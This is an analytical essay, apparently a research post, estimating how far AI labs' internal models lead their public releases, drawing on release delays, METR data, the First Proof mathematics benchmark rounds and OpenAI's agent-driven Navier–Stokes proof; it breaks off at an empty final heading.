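Customers normally learn when a model is released, but not when its developer began using it internally. Anthropic published that earlier date for Mythos Preview. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues count at least six weeks of internal use before the company announced the model.

Outsiders had to guess how long OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra before its release. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its researchers use AI, charts their daily spending on coding agents at customer prices. The median researcher spent about $150 a day in early July and about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the jump began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as Astra. If so, they had it about six weeks before the public did. A bigger budget or a better harness could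 also have caused the jump.

The date of a model's first internal use is ambiguous because staff can work with checkpoints while training continues. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes switched to a further-trained version of the model during the project. Customers may therefore get a better model than the one staff first used.

Measuring the capability gap requires giving the best internal model and the best public model the same tests at about the same time, which usually only the lab can do. METR has come closer than most outsiders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. But the purpose of that access was to assess the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes.

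METR's best-known measurements cover public models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes a model's result once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. Testing usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models entirely. People who judge the state of AI from METR's chart are therefore looking at models that the labs may already have surpassed.

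### Internal results and later releases

The table below compares internal models that produced a notable result with the public models that seem to match them, as of early December 2026. The last column marks claims that are supported only by a company's own statements.

| Date | Internal model | Result | Public match | Delay | Company's word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | DeepSeekMath-V2 (open-weight), November 2025 | 4 months | How OpenAI ran the model; DeepSeek's score |
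| February 2026 | OpenAI's First Proof model | Solved several research-level problems | Perhaps GPT-5.4 (March) or GPT-5.5 (April) | 1 to 2 months, if either matches | The model's overall strength |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Advanced hacking ability | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 3.5 months | The date staff got access |
| May 2026 | Unnamed OpenAI model | Disproved the unit distance conjecture | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on sale since April | None for this problem | The model's overall strength |
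| August 2026 | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | Solved ten open problems | Claude Fable, on sale since June, for about half; Astra itself, September 3 | 0 to 1 month | How many other problems it failed to solve |
| July to October 2026 | Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 | Better test scores than any public model | Perhaps Claude Fable 5.2, November | At least 3 months for Model 2 | The scores, though METR saw them |
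| September 2026 | OpenAI model in training since August 28 | Solved Navier–Stokes | None known | 3 months so far | That it is "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" |
| November 2026 | Unreleased research version of Claude | Helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | None known | Still open | How much stronger it is than public Claude models |

When a public model has matched an internal model's result, the delay has ranged from zero to about four months. That is slightly shorter than the three to six months Nardo assumed, but the matches are loose, because a public model that reproduces one internal result may still be weaker on everything else.

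Too little time has passed for the most recent internal models to have long delays, so the short completed delays aren't evidence that labs now release faster, and the blank entries aren't evidence that they have stopped releasing. The table also includes only models that a company or an evaluator chose to discuss publicly.

The olympiad model shows how hard it can be to trace a model from the lab to its public release. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek promised a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*. He described it as a general model, not a mathematics specialist, that would fix some of the limitations of existing models. A later product could contain the same advances under another name, after months of further training. The table therefore uses DeepSeek's open-weight model as the match,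 since DeepSeek reported a gold-medal score on the same 2025 problems.

A mathematician working with a Claude model that the public can't use proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Business Today, summarizing an Axios report, cites the model as an example of how far unreleased systems have advanced. The proof was the joint work of the mathematician and the model, and nobody has published a comparison with Fable 5.2 on the same problem with the same help.

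### What people inside the labs report

The best evidence on the capability gap comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the data included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4 and reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October.

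METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

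Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate, so three months of progress now equals nearly six at the old rate. Outsiders can therefore underestimate how fast a lab is moving as well as how far it has got.

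Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

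In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells to vetted customers.

The ratio of two is probably the closest thing to a direct estimate of what the newer models add, but it is weak. People are poor judges of how long work would have taken without a tool, and the staff may have become better at using AI in the meantime. The ratio also compares the internal model with one from several months earlier, rather than with the best public model available in October.

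Accounts from OpenAI are less specific. The company described a "step change" in the performance of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and said the model was still improving. Business Today reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies' unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than their public ones. Some of the employees thought their companies should stop training new models. That suggests they believe the gap is large, but "far more capable" could mean twice as capable or a hundred times as capable.

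### From months to a factor

A *time horizon* can be used to roughly convert a delay into a difference in ability. It is METR's estimate of the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI agent succeeds in 50% of attempts. GPT-5's time horizon is about two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon describes the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model can work alone.

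In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. If internal models improve at that pace too, the difference between an internal and a public model is

factor = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6).

The best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. With a lead of three months, a lab would have a model with a horizon about 1.8 times as long (2^0.83), or about 48 hours. With a lead of six months, the horizon would be about 3.2 times as long as the public one (2^1.67), or about 86 hours. In eight-hour working days, these three horizons are about three and a half, six and eleven days.

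The result is sensitive to the doubling time. If a lab's internal horizons doubled every 1.8 months, a three-month lag would be enough to make them 3.2 times as long as public ones. This is possible, since METR found that Anthropic has sped up, but the acceleration figure comes from benchmark scores and may not apply to time horizons.

### Why a longer time horizon may not mean more research

A model that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long does not produce 1.8 times as many discoveries, because the benefit depends on how long the steps of a project are. The internal model may add very little when the public model can handle every step, but it may determine whether a project succeeds when one essential step is too long for the public model.

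METR's tasks also differ from ordinary research. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can usually check. The people whose times METR uses are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they have little background in each task, so an employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

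OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Because the agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on this work is perhaps three hours, around a tenth of what the best public models reach in METR's tests.

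Performance also varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs its models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like this that forecasts based on time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside a lab. The OpenAI figures support Naam on the level of ability, but they are weaker evidence against rapid progress, since success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam replies that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle at 80% reliability has grown much more slowly than forecast.

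AI may improve even more slowly at some parts of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its employees found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, which is possible for many problems in mathematics and programming but rarely for choosing a research direction. A lab six months ahead might have a large advantage in proving theorems but only a small one in deciding which theorems are worth proving.

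Anthropic's own figures suggest that large gains on individual tasks can lead to much smaller gains in overall progress. Staff said they were 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved about twice as fast. Some of the difference may be exaggeration in the self-reports, and much of the rest could come from steps that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Outsiders face the same kind of limits, so using a public model that is half as useful may reduce their output by much less than half.

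### What lengthens or shortens the gap

Government review has recently become a cause of delay in releasing models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a month. The added delay could be shorter if the government tests a model while the company is still doing its own checks, since staff would have had the model during that time anyway.

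The government can also take a model off the market. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security site Lawfare, describes the framework and such interventions together as a licensing system in practice. It notes that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that fears a forced withdrawal has a reason to delay releasing a model until officials are comfortable with it.

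Anthropic has since chosen to pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause lengthens the release gap. But Amodei also announced two measures that slow the lab itself. Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and staff will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make AI more capable. Whether the capability gap grows depends on which takes longer, improving the filters or resuming the research.

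OpenAI's experience suggests that restrictions on one model do not stop research on others. On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company limited work on it to more secure computer systems. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A delay to the strongest model may therefore slow a lab's progress less than the length of the delay suggests.

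Commercial pressure, by contrast, pushes labs to release models sooner. Customers could buy Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI imposed those restrictions. But customers also expect a finished product, and Tworek said the olympiad model was taking time partly because public releases now need a high level of polish. A research team can tolerate a model that is slow, expensive or awkward in conversation, so it can start using one well before the model is ready to sell.

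Labs might also choose partial releases. Business Today reports that one option under consideration is to offer advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing their full abilities to the public. The gap would then differ between groups. A mathematician with access to the right application might be weeks behind lab staff, while everyone else might be a year behind.

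### What the open-weight lag measures

The best measurement of a delay between models compares open-weight models with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

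For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was released on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro was already on sale with a score of 157.7, about six points higher.

Epoch can compare open and closed models because outsiders can test both. A "closed" model here is one whose developer sells access but keeps the weights private, so the four-month gap is between two groups of public models. Lab staff are further ahead. If open-weight models are four months behind Fable 5, and Fable 5 reached customers three and a half months after staff got Mythos Preview, then someone who relies on open weights is about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's staff. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a factor of about 4.

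The four-month figure shows that once an ability is on sale, other developers can usually reproduce much of it within months, so a lab can't keep it exclusive for long by keeping the weights private. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, though, the figure is much weaker evidence about abilities that no lab has put on sale.

If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped selling new models while open-weight developers kept improving theirs, the open-weight lag that Epoch measures would shrink toward zero, even if lab staff were pulling further ahead with internal models.

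## First Proof: internal and public models on unpublished problems

The most direct way to measure the capability gap is to give an internal model and the best public models the same research problems in the same week. That has happened once, in February 2026, through First Proof, a project university mathematicians set up to test AI on their own work. OpenAI and Google tried its first ten problems with systems outsiders couldn't use, while the organizers tried them with public models. The organizers have since held two more rounds, in June and October, for public models only.

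### Why the answers have to be unpublished

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof. Ten of them each supplied a question from their own research whose answer they had found but not yet posted online or presented in a talk. A model can't have memorized or looked up a proof that was never public, so participants could let their models search the web. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that models now search the literature and rephrase questions so well that it is hard to tell whether a model solved a problem or found an existing solution.

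A company could have learned the questions while the organizers were choosing them. The organizers tried about 20 candidates on public models over several weeks. They turned off the sharing of chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The mathematicians kept their answers private, so a company couldn't have learned the proofs this way.

Using unpublished problems keeps a model from copying a solution, but the model can still adapt a published proof of something similar. Tammy Kolda judged a public model's solution to problem 10 better than her own, then found its main idea in an existing paper. Martin Hairer had put a very short sketch of the answer to problem 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

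The problems are also small. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most were lemmas, which are intermediate steps in a larger argument. First Proof scores are therefore weak evidence about results like the Navier–Stokes proof, where an internal model's lead may be larger.

### February: the only round with an internal model

The organizers posted the questions with encrypted answers on February 5 and released the answers at the end of February 13. Anyone could take part with any system. The AI was supposed to work without human input on the mathematical ideas, but nobody enforced this, and the organizers did not grade the entries.

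They did test public models, giving the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on February 4 and 5. They used one ordinary prompt and one that told the model not to search the web. Each question's author then commented on the best answer. The table compares those comments with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own systems.

| Problem | Best answer from a public model | OpenAI's internal model | Google's Aletheia |
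|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stochastic analysis | Wrong | No claim | No answer |
| 2. Representation theory | Wrong | Wrong, after an initial claim of success | Correct |
| 3. Algebraic combinatorics | Trivial answer that the question ruled out | No claim | No answer |
| 4. Real-rooted polynomials | Wrong | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5. Algebraic topology | Right theorem, flawed proof | Probably correct | Correct |
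| 6. Spectral graph theory | No valid proof | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7. Lattices in Lie groups | Wrong | No claim | Correct |
| 8. Symplectic geometry | Gap that would take a lot of work to repair | No claim | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9. Tensor analysis | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10. Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| Total | 2, or 3 with problem 5 | 5 | 6, or 5 without problem 8 |

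Published totals vary, mostly because people counted at different times or by different standards. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* counts two successes for the public models, which matches the authors' verdicts on problems 9 and 10. A lenient grader could also count problem 5, where the best answers stated essentially the right theorem but sketched or garbled parts of the proof.

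Accounts differ on whether to credit OpenAI with five or six problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named six, including problem 2. The Sociable presents six as the later figure, but OpenAI withdrew problem 2 in its statement of February 20, which leaves five. Experts whom OpenAI consulted thought those five proofs had a high chance of being correct, which is weaker than a formal verdict.

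The first problems that OpenAI's unfinished model solved were 9 and 10, the same two that public models could solve. Problems 4 and 6, which the internal model solved only after further training, are the best evidence of a capability gap. On problem 6, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro offered no proof, and Gemini made some correct statements but explained only vaguely how to finish. Nikhil Srivastava, who wrote problem 4, concluded that the public model's strategy for it could not succeed.

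### How much of the lead was the model?

OpenAI's staff gave the internal model help that the organizers did not give the public ones. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. When experts commented on a proof, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of it. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Pachocki called the effort a "side-sprint" and acknowledged that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

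The organizers chose not to go back and forth with the public models, although they expected this would have produced better answers. Scientific American quoted Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asking how anyone could judge how much of a solution came from the AI once people were involved.

Google's team intervened less. Its research agent, Aletheia, has one component that writes a proof and another that checks it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team pasted in the questions word for word, passed each output through a fixed prompt that checked and formatted the proof, and never asked the agent to clarify anything. The team emailed the solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, so the agent can't have used the official answers.

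Google's staff ran two versions of the agent and chose the better solution for each problem. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, including the disputed problem 8. Feng and colleagues thought the rules allowed people to pick the best of many attempts, but warned that doing so offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to what the AI can do.

At least two academic mathematicians assessed each of Aletheia's solutions, but the verification was only partly independent because some of them had ties to Google. On problem 8, the experts agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a journal would accept such a sketchy argument after minor revisions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tests an AI proof checker, provides some outside support on problem 7. It also treats Aletheia's chosen proof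 as valid and the other version's proof as fatally flawed.

Aletheia's score is evidence against crediting OpenAI's lead to its internal model alone. The version that solved four problems used the same base model as that month's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was available to customers. Much of what outsiders lacked was the harness and the compute to run it. On problem 7, Aletheia used about ten times as much compute as Google had seen it use on any earlier problem.

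The two companies also succeeded on different sets of problems. They had only three in common and together covered eight of the ten. The mathematician Scott Armstrong and two colleagues reported using AI to solve problem 10 and also problem 3, which neither company solved, though both proofs were still being audited. The main lesson in Armstrong, Kempe and Munos's *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* is that one prompt isn't enough. The organizers' score of two or three is therefore a low estimate of what a determined outsider could have achieved with public models that week.

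Ten problems is also a small sample. OpenAI's internal model solved problems 4, 5 and 6, which the public models did not, and it missed nothing that they solved. If the two sides were equally good, each of those three problems would be like a coin toss, and the internal model would win all three one time in eight. If the public models get credit for problem 5, only two problems separate the sides, and the chance is one in four. February's result suggests a real gap, but luck and human help could account for it.

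### June: public models under supervision

For the second round, the organizers ran a formal test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each entry had to be code that called models publicly available on May 28. It had to take all ten problems at once and return its answers within 24 hours, with no human interaction but no limit on tokens. The organizers ran every entry on servers they controlled and published the code, logs and answers afterwards.

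The organizers tested only public models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools available to them, at least "given sufficient funding". Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* noted that Aletheia and the unreleased Claude Mythos were absent, and attributed this to the organizers' need to rule out human help. The public-access rule alone would have excluded Mythos.

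The organizers collected new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Gilbert, a participant, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 questions in the early stages. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies between March and September, and not to discuss their problems with AI systems except through services that retain no data. They then used such a service to try the candidate problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes.

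This screening removed two problems because the models' responses showed that published results already answered them or nearly did. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems. The organizers could not screen with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest version, because it was not available without data retention.

About 30 specialists graded the solutions at Harvard in early June. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist's correction without checking it. A correct proof could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level problems, answers absent from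 training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

The table gives the results for June and for the October round that followed.

| Round | System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6, or 7 allowing for a technical failure |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
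| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra, one prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

ProofCouncil is a harness that mainly calls GPT-5.5 Pro and occasionally models from Google and Anthropic. It returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's API. The organizers thought it would probably have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed that problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. This is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

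ProofCouncil's best result was on problem 5, about an equation that describes a randomly fluctuating quantity. The problem had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used a different argument that established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. No system made substantial progress on problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

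Problem 2 shows how much a model can do with a published method. Richard Schwartz, who had solved a famous problem about paper Möbius bands (strips joined with a half twist), wrote a variant that a model couldn't answer by quoting his theorem. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof, in places line by line and mostly without crediting him. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do the same fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

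The costs varied much more than the scores. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, ProofCouncil $3,186 and the UCLA harness $4,799. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT by itself, at about 41 times the cost. Princeton's Momus cost roughly $1,000, and its developers reported that technical faults had corrupted the run.

### October: higher scores at lower cost

For the October round, the organizers raised the page limit for human proofs to 12. They ran five systems between October 2 and 5, again with 24 hours each and no human input. About 30 referees then graded the anonymized solutions at Carnegie Mellon University. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each entry, all of them public.

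The scoring also changed. Referees rated each solution from -1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. According to First Proof's press release (2026), negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing for five problems, scoring zero on each. It got three of the other five right. An unaided system that gives no answer when it would otherwise be wrong may be more useful to a busy mathematician than its total score suggests.

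ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and Astra solved seven for $36 with a single prompt. In June, each had solved two fewer at a higher cost, counting as solved the problem ProofCouncil lost to a technical failure. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A harness did not always help, as MerLean also called Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did without a harness.

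Humanize, the open-weight entry, cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it gave contained major errors. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it about ten months behind on this kind of work, more than double the four-month lag Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks, though this estimate is based on only one system and ten problems.

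### What three rounds can establish

First Proof's later rounds are much better tests than the first, but they compare public models with one another, so they don't measure whether internal models give labs an advantage over outside experts. When the organizers tested Astra in early October, OpenAI had been training the stronger model behind the Navier–Stokes proof for more than a month. Anthropic's entry ran on Claude Opus 5.5, although the company already had better internal models. Neither company could have tried its internal models on the October problems before the answers came out, because the organizers kept both the problems and the answers secret until October 14.

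The rounds still give a rough idea of how long February's lead lasted. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on sale since April, solved five problems without help, as many as OpenAI's internal model had solved with help in February. The June problems had longer proofs, and weaker public models had already failed on all of them. If the June set was at least as hard as the February set, a public model had caught up by April, about two months later.

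That comparison is shaky because the organizers kept only problems that ordinary GPT-5.5 couldn't solve. GPT-5.5 would therefore have scored zero on the June set, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored five. Some of that difference reflects the Pro version's ability and the longer time it had, but some comes from the screening. If the organizers had tested an internal model on the same set, screening would also have inflated its lead over the models used for screening.

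Money from the companies is a smaller concern. The mathematicians received no funding for the February round. For June, they asked for unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems they were considering, and Anthropic and OpenAI donated. The October round also had support from Google.org and from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The donations helped pay for creating problems and grading solutions, including modest research funding for the referees but none for the editors. Referees who didn't know which system had written a solution could hardly have favored a donor, and others can check their reports in the published record. These safeguards don't protect the choice of what to test as well, although the rule against internal models doesn't obviously help the donors.

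### What a clean comparison would need

A clean comparison would allow internal models, as in February, and supervise the testing, as in June. The organizers would choose unpublished problems without screening them on either model being tested. The lab would commit to one checkpoint before seeing any problem, because in February OpenAI's model was still improving between attempts. The organizers would then test that checkpoint and the best public model in the same week.

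Each model would run once with a single prompt and once inside a shared harness with the same compute limit, producing four scores. Comparing the two models in the same setup would measure the capability gap, and comparing the two setups for the same model would measure what the harness and extra compute add. The compute limit would have to be in tokens or computing time, since an internal model has no public price. Nobody would give the models hints, and software would choose the final answer if a system made several attempts. Referees would grade all the solutions without knowing where they came from.

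The test would also need more than ten problems. In February, three of the ten problems separated OpenAI's model from the public ones. At that rate, 20 problems would give six such problems, and the chance of all six favoring the internal model by luck would be one in 64. With 30 problems, the internal model could lose one of nine, and the chance of it doing at least that well by luck would still be only about one in 50.

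Computing would be cheap by a lab's standards. At October's prices, 30 problems would cost about $100 for a single prompt to Astra and $5,700 for ProofCouncil. The main constraint is refereeing, because four runs of 30 problems would produce 120 solutions, about three times as many as specialists graded in June. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that one of the main findings of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

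The lab would have to provide records as well as access. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should assess the whole process behind a proof, including the model version, tools, resources and any human intervention. They also distinguish rerunning that process from independently reconstructing the proof's argument. The organizers could rerun the process by repeating the test when the lab releases its model, which would show whether customers had received something as good as the internal version.

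The main obstacle to testing unreleased models is that First Proof publishes the logs of every system it tests, which a lab would be reluctant to allow. The organizers could instead read the logs privately and publish only the answers and scores. Another difficulty is that the problems have to be fresh. Once the October answers were online, Ansatz's developers had to test their harness without web access so that it couldn't find them. They also had a second language model compare its results with the published answers instead of having experts review the proofs.

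In February, both sides seemed open to such a test. The organizers offered to make agreements to test the most advanced systems on their next problem set before releasing it, and OpenAI said it looked forward to discussing "a more rigorous experiment". OpenAI then entered a public model in June and another in October. First Proof's next round is due in the first half of January 2027, and the change it has announced is to test open-weight and closed systems separately.

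## Whether the advantage comes from the model or from computing power and staff

OpenAI's lead in February's First Proof round could have come from the internal model, the compute behind it or the staff who guided it. Two later efforts help to separate these explanations, because the company used the same unreleased model in both but with very different resources. In September it put thousands of agents and millions of dollars into the Navier–Stokes problem. In October it released hundreds of results, most of which took one agent and a few hours of compute.

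### What the Navier–Stokes agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance and ignoring its molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity, or blowup. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against blowup by smoothing out the motion.

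OpenAI's agents proved that blowup can happen. In their solution, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex spirals inward, stretches long and thin, and speeds up as it shrinks, until the speed becomes infinite while the total energy stays finite. No real fluid could reach infinite speed, so the proof means that the equations can stop describing real fluids.

The difficult part is the force, which the official problem requires to stay smooth throughout, because pushing infinitely hard would obviously make the speed infinite. According to Quanta Magazine, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already produced singularities in related equations by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, which they call layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combination needed a rough one. The remaining step was to make the combined force smooth.

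### How OpenAI ran the search

The effort began on September 1 as a test of the new model on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few other important ones. The agents worked in groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two that would confirm smoothness and two that would refute it, and staff assigned the two kinds to separate groups.

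Staff also set some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by finding a blowup that needs no outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents off the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof, about 10,000 agents working at once, had received ideas this way and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

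According to OpenAI, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own statements are consistent with this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that its executives said solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". Sébastien Bubeck estimated several million. The $6.5 million is only a guide to what a customer would pay, because the internal model has no price and the calculation leaves out the text the agents read.

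The remaining 170 billion tokens, worth about $8.5 million, went to the other problems. An outsider who did not know in advance which problem would be solved would have to budget for those tokens too.

### What the staff contributed

Buckmaster gives a rather different account of how OpenAI first described this work. He reported that on a call on September 6, OpenAI staff showed him a prompt and said they had simply given the model the problem statement. Alpöge had heard from Bubeck that the work involved "very little human input". During the call, Buckmaster wrote, other staff sent corrections over the company's internal chat. He learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with the version that has no outside force and trying easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt he had seen.

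The account OpenAI published two days later mentions the easier problems, the change of target and the pooling of ideas. It is hard to reconcile with "very little human input" if that phrase means staff typed in a problem and waited. But OpenAI describes no mathematical ideas from its staff. The agents produced both the Euler solution and the insights that staff passed between groups. Staff mostly managed the work, deciding where to use the computing power and when to share results.

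Buckmaster was suspicious because the agents had taken the same uncommon route as he and Alpöge, through a smooth force. He doubted that a model could find that route within days from the problem statement alone. The official statement lists the smooth-force versions, though, so a team covering all four versions would have sent some agents that way anyway. The rumor probably helped OpenAI more than the choice of version did, since it suggested that current AI could solve a Millennium problem and that money spent on trying might not be wasted.

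Outsiders could copy much of this management. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Google Research that pools ideas automatically. It generates many candidate strategies, has other copies of the model criticize them, and merges the strategies that survive, keeping the objections attached. A shared directory stores useful lemmas and failed approaches for later rounds. Google has since built the procedure into one of its products. Good judgment about when to abandon five famous problems for a sixth is harder to automate, but people outside the labs have it too.

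### Hundreds of results at a few hours each

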